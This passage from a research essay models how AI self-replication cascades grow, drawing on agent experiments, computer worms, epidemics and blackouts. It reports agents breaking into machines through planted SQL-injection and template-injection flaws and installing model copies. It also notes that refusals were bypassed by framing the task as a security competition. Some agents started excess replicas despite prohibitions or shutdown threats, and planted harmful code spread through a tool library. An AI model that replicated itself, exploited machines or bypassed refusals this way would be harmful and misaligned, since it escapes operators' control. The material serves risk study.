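Ordinary defences also help more when copies inherit what earlier copies find. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a method that raises the mean spread of its own lineage to 1.9. At $m = 0.9$ a cascade averages 10 copies, so about 1 in 1,000 cascades makes the discovery and about 1 in 1,300 never dies out. Lowering $m$ to 0.5 reduces the average to 2 copies and the chance that a cascade never dies out to about 1 in 6,500. The same defence made no difference against a rare flaw that was present from the start. Cadotte cites a 2003 model by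 Antia and colleagues that implies the same for diseases. A pathogen that spreads better, though still too weakly to cause an epidemic, has more opportunities to produce a variant that can cause one.

### What holds such a cascade back

These models are simplified, and whether a threshold exists depends on a few assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the number already running. That would fit a shared gate, such as a stolen key that lets every agent start others in parallel. But if each success opened the same 100 machines regardless of how many agents took part, additions would stay at 100 or fewer per interval while losses grew with the population. With $\mu = 0.2$, the expected population could not grow past 500.

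The need to coordinate can also reduce how much useful work the agents do. In the worked case, if useful work grows like $N^{0.72}$ instead of $N$, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a communication bottleneck makes useful work level off, with a scale of 1,500 agents, no population grows unless $\beta$ exceeds about 0.026, which is close to the lowest value fitted to the exploitation benchmark. If crowding makes large groups less productive, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

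Competition for the same machines counteracts cooperation. *Branching processes with interactions* (2017) and *On the speed of coming down from infinity for subcritical branching processes* (2025) let pairs of individuals affect births and deaths, so both effects grow roughly with the square of the population. If competition outweighs cooperation, the population can't grow without limit. Suppose each copy raises every other copy's replication rate by $b$ and removal rate by $c$. If those rates start at 0.9 and 1, a threshold exists only if $b$ exceeds $c$, and it is about $0.1/(b-c)$ copies. Sharing a method for finding machines may raise $b$, but it also sends more copies to the same machines.

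A defender can also suppress replication intermittently. Cadotte bounds the chance that a population leaves a range of abundances at the top when, within that range, the multiplier is at most 1.4 without suppression and at most 0.56 with it, and suppression occurs at least 40% of the time. The average multiplier can exceed one, but the average of its logarithm is negative. The chance is then at most $(u/b)^{0.3}$, where $u$ is the starting abundance and $b$ is now the top of the range. The exponent solves the same kind of equation as $\kappa$ did for changing environments. For a population that starts at a tenth of $b$, the bound is about 50%.

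Copies need a channel to share what they find, such as common memory or the message board through which OpenAI's agents exchanged discoveries in 2026. Blocking the channel keeps new discoveries from spreading. In both threshold models, the benefit of sharing depends on how many agents are currently running, so it disappears when their number falls. But a written method or a stored credential can outlast the copies that found it. Bringing the population below the old threshold may then no longer be enough, and the defender also has to revoke the credential or repair the flaw the method exploits.

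## Experiments: whether copies of one model succeed and fail together

Very large cascades can be far more likely when copies tend to succeed and fail together. How much more likely depends on the strength of this tendency, which experiments on AI agents can measure if they record which copies succeed against which targets. A target is a machine or task that a copy attempts.

### The correlation between copies

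Let $p$ be the average probability that a copy succeeds against a target. The correlation between two copies that try the same target is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both succeed}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ between the copies' outcomes is zero if the outcomes are independent and one if they always match. Swapping successes and failures leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so studies of shared failures also measure shared success.

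If $n$ copies try the same target, the number that succeed has variance $np(1-p)[1+(n-1)\rho]$, the formula given earlier for attempts within a burst. With 100 copies and $p = 0.05$, five succeed on average whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is 2.2 if the copies are independent, but 12 if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.3. At that correlation, 100 copies give as much information about $p$ as about three independent ones. If one copy succeeds, the chance that another does rises from 5% to 33.5%.

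Copies can be correlated even if they don't communicate and make their random choices separately, because some targets are easier than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this when one AI model writes code and another checks it. The probability that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the same cases are hard for both. The idea goes back to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's 1985 model of human-written software.

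For copies of one model the formula becomes simpler. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a copy succeeds against one particular target. Two copies both succeed against it with probability $\theta^2$, which averages to $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ over all targets, so

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This also explains why repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. Suppose 15% of targets have a weakness that gives every attempt a 33.5% chance of success, and attempts on the rest always fail. Then $p$ is again 0.05 and $\rho$ is 0.3. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 100 attempts on one target would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. Here they do so only 15% of the time, because more attempts don't help against the other 85% of targets.

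However, $\rho$ doesn't determine how likely most copies are to succeed together. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases all 100 copies succeed or fail together, with a 5% chance of success, and in the other 70% each copy succeeds independently with the same probability. Both $p$ and $\rho$ are the same as before, but the chance that more than half of the copies succeed is now 1.5%, compared with about 1 in 30,000 when 15% of targets have the weakness. Reporting only the average and the correlation from an experiment would miss this difference.

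Copies in a cascade mostly try different machines, so the correlation between their outcomes depends on how alike the machines are. If the machines all have the same flaw or all lack it, the outcomes are as strongly correlated as if the copies had tried a single target. If flaws are scattered at random among the machines, the correlation is close to zero.

### Replication against planted weaknesses

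Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents can break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs. In each run, the prompt gave an agent the address of a target machine running a web application with one planted weakness. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

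The weaknesses belonged to four common classes: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. Against the first target, excluding runs in which the agent refused, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were installing a copy of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own weights.

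Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could attack the next target. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The first two stages each used a different class of weakness, and the third combined two. The results for the separate steps show a different pattern, so these figures should not be read as success rates by class.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
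|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 of 124 | 114 of 114 | 94 of 421 |
| Gained full control of the target | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Produced a working copy after gaining control | 30% | 9% | 7% |
| Produced a working copy overall | 19% | 9% | 6% |

The first target was the hardest to break into but yielded the highest proportion of working copies, so the decline from 19% to 6% comes from failures to transfer and start the model after the break-in. The agent had instructions to hand this work to a second agent, but in 126 of the 202 runs that failed after the break-in, the second agent never started. The other failures typically occurred because a transfer timed out or an agent ran out of space in its context window. If all three stages had the same success rate, differences this large would appear about one time in 20, so the decline is barely distinguishable from chance.

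If one nevertheless treats the three stages as equally likely targets, the formula for $\rho$ gives about 0.03 for producing a working copy and 0.16 for gaining control. Even 0.03 would double the standard deviation of the number of successes among 100 copies. But three stages are far too few for a real estimate, and the weakness is not the only difference between them. Agents at the later stages ran on saved states of machines that earlier agents had set up, so one set-up mistake could have affected many runs.

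Refusals varied much more than successes, from none at the second stage to 78% at the third. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task, for instance as a security competition, could get past these refusals. In a real cascade, copies might pass on the same prompt, as they did in Palisade's longest chain. If refusal depends on the wording, most copies given that prompt would refuse or most would comply.

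That chain used Qwen3.6-27B on four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one prompt to the first agent, three new copies appeared one after another in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. Each agent had one designated target, so no copy could start more than one other. The chain shows that copies can go on replicating, but it can't be used to estimate the mean spread or the correlation.

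A copy with a 33% success rate would have a mean spread above one if it could find four such targets, but it is doubtful that it could. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

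Planting a weakness in every target has another drawback for measuring dependence, because it removes the difference between machines that have a flaw and machines that don't. Suppose only 1 machine in 100 has the flaw, and a copy succeeds 19% of the time on those machines and never on the others. The correlation between copies that try the same machine is then about 0.19. If copies succeeded 81% of the time when the flaw was present, the correlation would be about 0.81. The results of a better model's copies are therefore more strongly correlated, because they depend less on each copy's luck and more on whether the flaw is there.

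### Agents that start several replicas at once

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. In one of its two scenarios, an agent managed an online service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which one command can change how many instances of a program run. When user requests slowed the service down, the agent could start replicas of itself to share the load. The researchers counted how many it started in each of ten trials.

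Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 replicas over ten trials and never more than the task required, which suggests that the task required two per trial. Qwen2.5-72B started 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial. GPT-4o started 38 but exceeded the requirement in only one trial. If the task required two, GPT-4o started at most 18 replicas in the other nine trials, and so at least 20 in that one.

The agent started 20 replicas in one trial, in a burst that came from routine administration of a service, and two in each of the other nine. If it had started replicas independently at an average of 3.8 per trial, the chance of 20 or more in any given trial would be about 4 in a billion. The variance across trials is 29, compared with 3.8 for independent starts. One burst in ten trials gives a poor estimate of how often such bursts happen, but it is enough to rule out a Poisson distribution.

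Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. They measure this by whether an agent starts more replicas than it needs, which is a mild form of losing control. The replicas were extra instances of a service on a cluster that the agent had permission to manage. The counts include only replicas started by the first agent, so they describe the offspring distribution of one parent and not later generations.

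The same study offers some evidence on shared instructions. For four models, Zhang and colleagues repeated the ten trials with instructions that forbade the agent from using cluster resources, and again with a threat of shutdown. The table shows how often the agent started at least one replica. The last column gives the correlation between copies that receive the same instructions, assuming each of the three versions is equally likely.

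| Model | Ordinary instructions | Resources forbidden | Shutdown threat | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

The values of $\rho$ are rough because there were so few trials, and real instructions would not come in three equally likely versions. But the differences between models are large. Copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet all started replicas or all refrained, depending on the instructions, while copies of Qwen3-32B almost always started replicas. An operator who wanted to stop a population of agents with a new instruction would therefore get very different results from different models, and every copy of one model might respond the same way.

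### A branching model tested on a shared library

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it compares a branching model with observed spread. It studies coding agents that save the tools they write in a library and later retrieve old tools as examples for new ones. The researchers planted harmful code in a few entries and observed whether agents reproduced it in their own tools, which other tasks could then retrieve. The individuals in this branching process are library entries that contain the harmful code, not copies of an AI model. An entry reproduces when an agent retrieves it and copies the harmful code into a new tool.

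Wu and colleagues estimate the mean spread as

$$m = c \cdot q \cdot \phi,$$

where $c$ is the chance that an agent reproduces the harmful code after retrieving an infected entry, $q$ is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the entry, and $\phi$ is the fraction of newly written tools that stay in the library. They treat the process as a Galton–Watson process, with the same $c$, $q$ and $\phi$ for every infected entry and in every round.

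To test the model, they removed the planted entries after the first round and followed the infection for five more rounds. Observed growth is the average factor by which the share of tasks producing an infected tool changed from one round to the next.

| Model | Predicted mean spread | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 |
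| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 |

The model predicts growth in all six cases, but the infection grew in only two. Wu and colleagues describe the predictions as roughly ten times too high, though the ratios range from 1.5 to 12. Part of this gap arises because a share of tasks can't exceed 100%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next started at about 35%. Even if every task had produced an infected tool by the fifth round, the observed growth would have been only 1.24 per round, so the observed figures can't test a prediction of 7.33.

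But this ceiling doesn't explain the infections that nearly disappeared. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, the infected tools the agents had written were never retrieved in the later rounds, despite 765 opportunities for each model. Wu and colleagues had measured $q$ by adding one infected tool at a time to the original library. In the actual experiment, these tools had to compete with everything else the agents had written. DeepSeek's tools were useful for only a narrow set of tasks, so they often competed for the same places.

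The assumption that failed was therefore that each entry's chances do not depend on the other entries. Here the dependence limited the infection, as competition for machines might limit a population of AI copies. The reproduction rate $c$ held up better. In the four models whose infected tools were retrieved, agents reproduced the harmful code from those tools 1.01 to 1.44 times as often as from the planted ones.

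The infection rate also varied widely between tasks. With the planted entries in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced an infected tool in 42% of tasks overall, but in 84% of tasks from the software project pytest, 16% from Django and none from SymPy, because the planted tools matched the work of some projects better than others. If all the agents in a population worked on the same project, equally likely to be pytest or SymPy, the correlation between their outcomes would be about 0.7.

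All entries also share the rate at which new tools replace old ones. With the planted entries still in the library, the infection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not grow when a quarter of the other entries changed each round. When half changed, it levelled off at about 53% of tasks. When three quarters changed, it was at 60% in the fifth round and still rising. Each setting had only one five-round cascade, which is enough to show this effect on average growth but not how much cascade sizes vary under the same conditions.

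### Programs and answers that fail together

Researchers have studied dependence more directly in AI-written software. Engineers have long considered running several programs for the same task and taking a majority vote, which works best if the programs fail independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written programs do, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. They took five samples from each model for each combination of programming language and prompting style.

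The experiment compared pairs of programs for the same problem. If one program fails $F_1$ of $T$ tests and the other fails $F_2$, they would share $F_1F_2/T$ failures on average by chance. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share an average of 0.9 failures. On average across the problems, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The typical excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on tests with extreme or unusual inputs.

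The baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so a few difficult tests are enough to produce an excess. This may not matter for a population of copies, because difficulty that all copies face is one reason they fail together. The effect of using the same model is smaller. Pairs from one model exceeded pairs from different models by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 0.78 on unusual ones. Replacing a uniform population with a mixture of models would therefore reduce the dependence but leave most of it. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference.

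Nogueira and colleagues also found that a vote among five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program. Ron and colleagues ran 48 programs, from different combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, on a million random inputs each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

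The correlation calculated for each pair of programs is the same quantity as $\rho$. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The remaining 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so their correlation is one. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

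These failures were also rare. Every program had passed 200 random test cases before the main experiment, but a mistake that affects 400 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 cases. A small test can therefore miss a flaw that nearly a whole population shares. Ron and colleagues generated one program per combination, so their results don't show how closely repeated runs of a single model agree. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

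Different models also often choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and more than 99% for two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection. More accurate models agreed more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

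$\rho$ measures whether two copies are wrong on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring the tail. Of more than 12,000 questions, it found 160 that all 37 models failed. Even if each model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. Some of the 160 may have had an incorrect answer key, which would also make every model fail together.

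These studies compare different models, and copies of one model presumably agree more. But replicating onto another machine is a much longer task than answering a question or writing a program. A longer task gives each copy more chances to fail for reasons that don't affect the others, such as a transfer timing out, and this could make the correlation in replication considerably lower.

### Measuring the joint distribution

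None of these experiments reports how many copies out of a large group succeeded against each of many targets. Palisade's tests come closest to real replication, but they used only four targets, all with planted weaknesses, and report success rates for separate runs. The software studies cover many tasks and measure joint failures, but they don't test self-replication.

A suitable experiment would run many copies of one model against each target and record how many succeed. The targets should include machines with no known weakness, in roughly the proportion found in practice, because a set of uniformly vulnerable machines would make $\rho$ look too small. Some groups of copies should share a prompt, a credential or a saved machine state, and others should receive different ones, so that the experiment can separate the effects of sharing from the difficulty of the target.

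The number of targets matters more than the number of copies per target. In one of the two earlier examples with $p = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.3$, more than half of 100 copies succeed against 1.5% of targets. In the other, this almost never happens. An experiment with 200 targets would have a 95% chance of including at least one such target in the first case and less than a 1% chance in the second. With four targets, the chance in the first case would be 6%.

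Such an experiment would take 20,000 runs. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and that a suitable machine costs $1 to $2 an hour. If each run needs two machines, the experiment would cost $20,000 to $80,000, which a laboratory or a government institute could afford. But it would measure only one generation. To estimate how much the mean spread changes over time, researchers would have to repeat the measurement as defenders repair flaws and prices change.

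## Observed outbreaks: computer worms, epidemics and blackouts

Unlike the experiments on AI agents, computer worms and epidemics have run through many generations, and researchers have counted the machines or people involved. Engineers can also simulate thousands of blackouts on a model of a real power grid.

### Worms that exploit a shared flaw

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003 through one flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many machines didn't have it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and treats this as a lower bound. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

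*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. This implies that each copy infected about five new machines a minute. (The paper gives seven, which is the number of doublings per minute.) Even if operators had cleaned every machine an hour after its infection, each early copy would have infected about 300 others on average. To bring this mean spread below one, operators would have had to patch 299 of every 300 vulnerable machines in advance.

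Slammer therefore resembles a cascade whose mean spread is high, drawn once and then fixed. Its size depended mainly on how many machines had the flaw. Two other worms of the period also infected most of the machines vulnerable to them.

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | more than 359,000 | doubled about every 37 minutes |
| Slammer, January 2003 | at least 75,000 | doubled every 8.5 seconds at first |
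| Witty, March 2004 | about 12,000 | reached most vulnerable machines in 45 minutes |

The Witty worm attacked security products from a single company. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, or 3 for every million internet addresses. Their owners had installed firewall software, so they were more careful than most, but the worm appeared one day after the flaw was announced. A flaw present in a tiny share of machines can therefore still support a cascade of thousands, if copies can search quickly enough.

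The copies of Witty also shared a weakness. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that an error in how the worm chose addresses kept it from reaching 10% of them. Every copy skipped the same addresses, so more copies did not help.

Defenders did little to limit either outbreak. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Half of the machines infected with Witty were inactive after 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the worm damaging disks until the machines crashed.

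These worms are not a representative sample of cascades, because researchers study the worms that spread widely and there is no comparable count of those that died out after a few machines. The three outbreaks show that a shared flaw can push the mean spread far above one, but not how often this happens, and that frequency determines the tail.

### Worms that spread through stolen credentials

Programmers download reusable pieces of JavaScript code, called packages, from a public registry named npm. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread there. It stole credentials from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintained.

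Reports differ on the size of the npm compromise, probably because some counted packages and others counted versions. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency dated 23 September, gives over 500 compromised packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), from the same day, gives over 180. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news summary, gives 195 packages with more than 500 malicious versions, from dozens of maintainers' accounts.

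GitHub, which runs npm, ended this wave centrally. It removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). This was a shared revocation of the kind analysed earlier, because a single decision by GitHub lowered the mean spread of every copy at once.

A second wave began on 24 November with changed code. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. The worm published the data it stole in public code repositories. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack*, by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 25,000 of these repositories under about 350 accounts. That is about 70 repositories per account, so the repository count is a poor measure of how many developers the worm had reached.

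Victims differed greatly in how much they spread the infection. The software company Postman had 17 of its packages hijacked, and Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that infected versions were available for about six hours. At Trigger.dev, another software company, an engineer's machine was infected about 16 hours after the malicious packages appeared, but none of the company's own packages were infected. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), repeating figures from Wiz, attributes more than 60% of infections to two packages. This concentration fits the pattern of bursts.

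The second wave was harder to end. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* says it was mainly contained in late November but describes infections that lingered for weeks, partly because organizations had overlooked packages that other software depended on. According to Xcitium, more than 60% of the stolen npm credentials still worked in early December. The registry could remove packages centrally, but many credentials remained valid until their owners acted.

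Stolen credentials can also start a new cascade. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can keep them and use them weeks or months later. Wiz reports that the worm published one victim's credentials in unrelated victims' accounts, so cleaning one account didn't necessarily protect its owner.

Further waves followed in 2026. Akamai, an internet services company, describes one that began on 11 May, and the worm's source code became public the next day. In the following months, GitHub introduced or announced several changes, including an optional second approval before a package goes public and a three-day wait before its automatic update tool proposes a new release. The wait gives defenders time to detect an infected version before it spreads, which affects the size of a cascade more than faster cleanup does.

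### How unevenly people spread disease

Researchers usually know how many machines a worm infected in total, but not how many each copy infected. Epidemiologists who trace contacts can count how many people each patient infected and use those counts to estimate the dispersion parameter $k$ of the negative binomial model. $k$ is small when a few individuals cause most infections.

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, did this for eight diseases. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, they estimated a $k$ of 0.16. In the fitted model, 73% of patients were barely infectious, while 6% would each infect more than eight others on average. Their calculations also showed the trade-off described earlier for bursts, in which outbreaks are rarer but more explosive.

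Estimates of how unevenly COVID-19 spreads vary. The study of outbreak sizes outside China cited earlier estimated $k$ at about 0.1, with 10% of cases causing 80% of transmission. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2*, traced contacts in Hunan, China, and attributed 80% of transmission to 15% of cases. Adam, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering and superspreading potential of SARS-CoV-2 infections in Hong Kong*, attributed the same share to 19% of 1,038 cases. The average patient in the Hong Kong data infected only about 0.6 others, so the observed chains were subcritical.

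The last column of the table applies each $k$ to a cascade with a mean spread of 0.9.

| Outbreak | $k$ | Chance of a cascade of more than 1,000 at $m = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 outside China | 0.10 | 1 in 650 |
| SARS, Singapore | 0.16 | 1 in 830 |
| COVID-19, Hunan | 0.30 | 1 in 1,400 |
| COVID-19, Hong Kong | 0.43 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Poisson offspring, for comparison | none | 1 in 100,000 |

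This probability varies by a factor of about three across the disputed values of $k$, but assuming Poisson offspring would make it at least 45 times too low.

The causes of this unevenness are less clear, but some are biological. *Heterogeneity in transmissibility and shedding SARS-CoV-2 via droplets and aerosols* (Chen, Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed measurements and concluded that differences in the amount of virus in patients' airways help to explain why COVID-19 spread less evenly than the 2009 influenza pandemic. Settings also matter. In Hong Kong, patients who passed the virus on in social settings infected more people than those who passed it on at home. In Hunan, the risk grew with the length and closeness of contact. Biology and setting can also combine, as in Hong Kong's Amoy Gardens housing estate, where investigators traced more than 300 SARS cases to one infected visitor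 and a faulty drainage system.

The tail depends on whether the unevenness comes from individual patients or from settings they share. Take 100 patients with $m = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$. If their rates of spread are independent, the next generation averages 90 cases, with a standard deviation of 30. If all 100 share one rate, perhaps because of the same holiday or the same lapse in precautions, the standard deviation is 285. The distribution of infections per patient, and therefore $k$, is the same in both cases. A single bar or hospital ward falls between these extremes, because it links only the infections caused by the few patients who were there.

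An estimate of $k$ from pooled contact tracing describes how the number of new infections varies from one parent case to another. To find out whether these numbers also depend on one another, researchers have to record which parent cases were infectious at the same time and place.

### Power lines that fail together

Researchers can measure this second kind of dependence in a power grid because the same lines can fail in many different blackouts. When a line fails, its power flows through other lines, some of which may overheat and shut down even if they are far from the first line.

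In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) studied 24 snapshots of the Texas grid, one at high demand and one at low demand for each season over three years. For each snapshot they simulated 5,000 cascades with a physical model. Each simulation removed some randomly selected lines, recalculated the flows, removed any line that overheated, and repeated this until no more lines failed. The cascade size is the number of lines that failed after the initial removal.

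They first calculated each line's vulnerability, the fraction of cascades in which it fails. These fractions determine the average cascade size whether or not lines fail independently, and if lines did fail independently, they would determine the whole distribution of sizes. The actual variance was larger than independence would imply in all 24 snapshots, by between 18% and almost 3,900%. In the most extreme snapshot it was nearly 40 times the independent value, so the standard deviation was more than six times as large. If independence implied a standard deviation of 4 lines, for instance, the true value would be about 25, and a cascade 40 lines above the average would be 1.6 standard deviations out instead of 10.

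Yang and colleagues then looked for groups of lines that tend to fail together, which they call co-susceptible. Their measure takes the cascades in which at least one line in a group fails, and compares the average number of failures in the group with the number expected if the lines failed independently. It is zero for independent lines and one if the whole group always fails together. For example, suppose ten lines each fail in 1% of cascades. If they failed independently, a cascade that hit at least one of them would hit 1.05 on average. An actual average of 6 would give a score of 0.55.

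An algorithm built the groups from lines whose failures had a correlation above 0.4. It found 171 groups of three or more lines across the 24 snapshots, and the groups generally contained more lines in total when demand was high. The final model uses only the vulnerabilities and the correlations within groups, and treats different groups as independent. Its cascade sizes were statistically indistinguishable from the simulated ones in 21 of the 24 snapshots. The other three all had high demand, and Yang and colleagues think the mismatch came mainly from dependence among three or more lines, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

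This success doesn't show that the model is accurate in the far tail. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with 5,000 simulated cascades and 3,000 samples from the model, it can miss a gap of about 3 percentage points. A model could therefore get the largest 3% of cascades badly wrong and still pass. The comparison also uses the same simulated cascades that supplied the model's correlations, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict blackouts under new conditions.

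Yang and colleagues leave open why particular lines fail together. Demand doesn't vary within a snapshot, so it can't explain why lines fail together in one. One overload may cause the next, or the initial failures may redirect power onto all of a group's lines at once, and the paper's correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Common cause or contagion

Every outbreak record has the same ambiguity, because cases can cluster either through a common cause or through contagion, where each case triggers the next. The distinction matters for AI copies because a common cause may disappear by itself, while contagion continues as long as the copies can find targets.

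Shannon and Moore saw 110 machines infected in the first ten seconds of the Witty worm. A single copy sending packets to random addresses at the worm's average speed would be expected to find only about 0.01 vulnerable machines in that time. They concluded that the attacker had launched the worm from many machines at once, using either a prepared list of targets or machines the attacker already controlled. Kumar and colleagues found that 110 of the 135 infected machines at one US military site had appeared within those ten seconds, and inferred that the attacker had used a prepared list.

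Errata Security (2014), a security blog, argues instead that the worm spread by very fast contagion. Some of the vulnerable machines monitored the traffic of entire networks, and a packet sent to any address on such a network could infect them, so the calculation for a machine with one address doesn't apply to them. The worm's packets also contained leftover data that later copies inherited. A hundred separate starts should have left about a hundred variants of this data, but the blog found two.

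Kumar and colleagues had considered fast infection of monitoring machines and rejected it, because many of the machines became active before any infecting packet had reached their own block of addresses. But according to a blog post by Errata Security that was not peer reviewed, the Army's machines monitored networks elsewhere and only had their own addresses in that block. If so, packets sent to those other networks could have infected them, and the check doesn't rule out contagion. The question remains unsettled, even though two research telescopes (networks of unused addresses that record stray traffic) captured millions of the worm's packets. An analyst estimating the worm's rate of spread from those ten seconds would get completely different answers from the two accounts.

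Records of package attacks have the same problem. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, defines a wave as at least three packages whose first malicious versions follow one another within 72 hours. This definition is useful for counting, but attacks other than worms can also meet it. A week before the first Shai-Hulud wave, an attacker deceived one maintainer and infected 18 packages in a single burst. Shai-Hulud itself may have started from several accounts. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) judges it to be a direct consequence of an earlier compromise in August. If that compromise exposed many credentials, part of the apparent early growth in September came from separate starts.

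Economists studying company defaults have developed a partial solution. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) used data on US corporations from 1979 to 2004. They estimated each company's default rate over time from its financial condition, its stock return, interest rates and the stock market. They then added up the rates of all companies and divided the record into periods with the same expected number of defaults. If that number is 8, a period might last two months in a recession and more than a year in a boom.

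Dividing the record in this way removes the effect of the conditions Das and colleagues had measured. If those conditions explained all the dependence, the number of defaults per period would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. They found more clustering than that. Either their estimated rates were wrong, or companies shared some unmeasured influence, or defaults triggered other defaults. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

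In a follow-up study, *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added an unmeasured factor common to all companies. On their test portfolios, models without this factor underestimated extreme losses about tenfold.

Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in Corporate Defaults*, used nearly the same defaults but a different model of the default rates, and found no excess clustering. They also noted that the test can't detect contagion that works through the measured conditions. If one default lowers other companies' share prices, their estimated default rates rise, and the test treats the further defaults as expected.

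This limitation is useful for AI copies. An operator would include the number of running copies in the expected replication rate, so ordinary branching would pass the test, and excess clustering would indicate something else the copies share. With 500 replications in 50 periods and 10 expected in each, the operator would detect an excess if the variance was about a third above the mean, which corresponds to shared swings of about 18% in the replication rate. Swings of 50%, which produced a tail exponent of 1.8 in the theory of changing environments, would make the variance almost four times the mean. The periods must be short enough that conditions stay roughly constant within each one, and the test would still miss a rare flaw that never appeared in the record.

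### What carries over to AI copies

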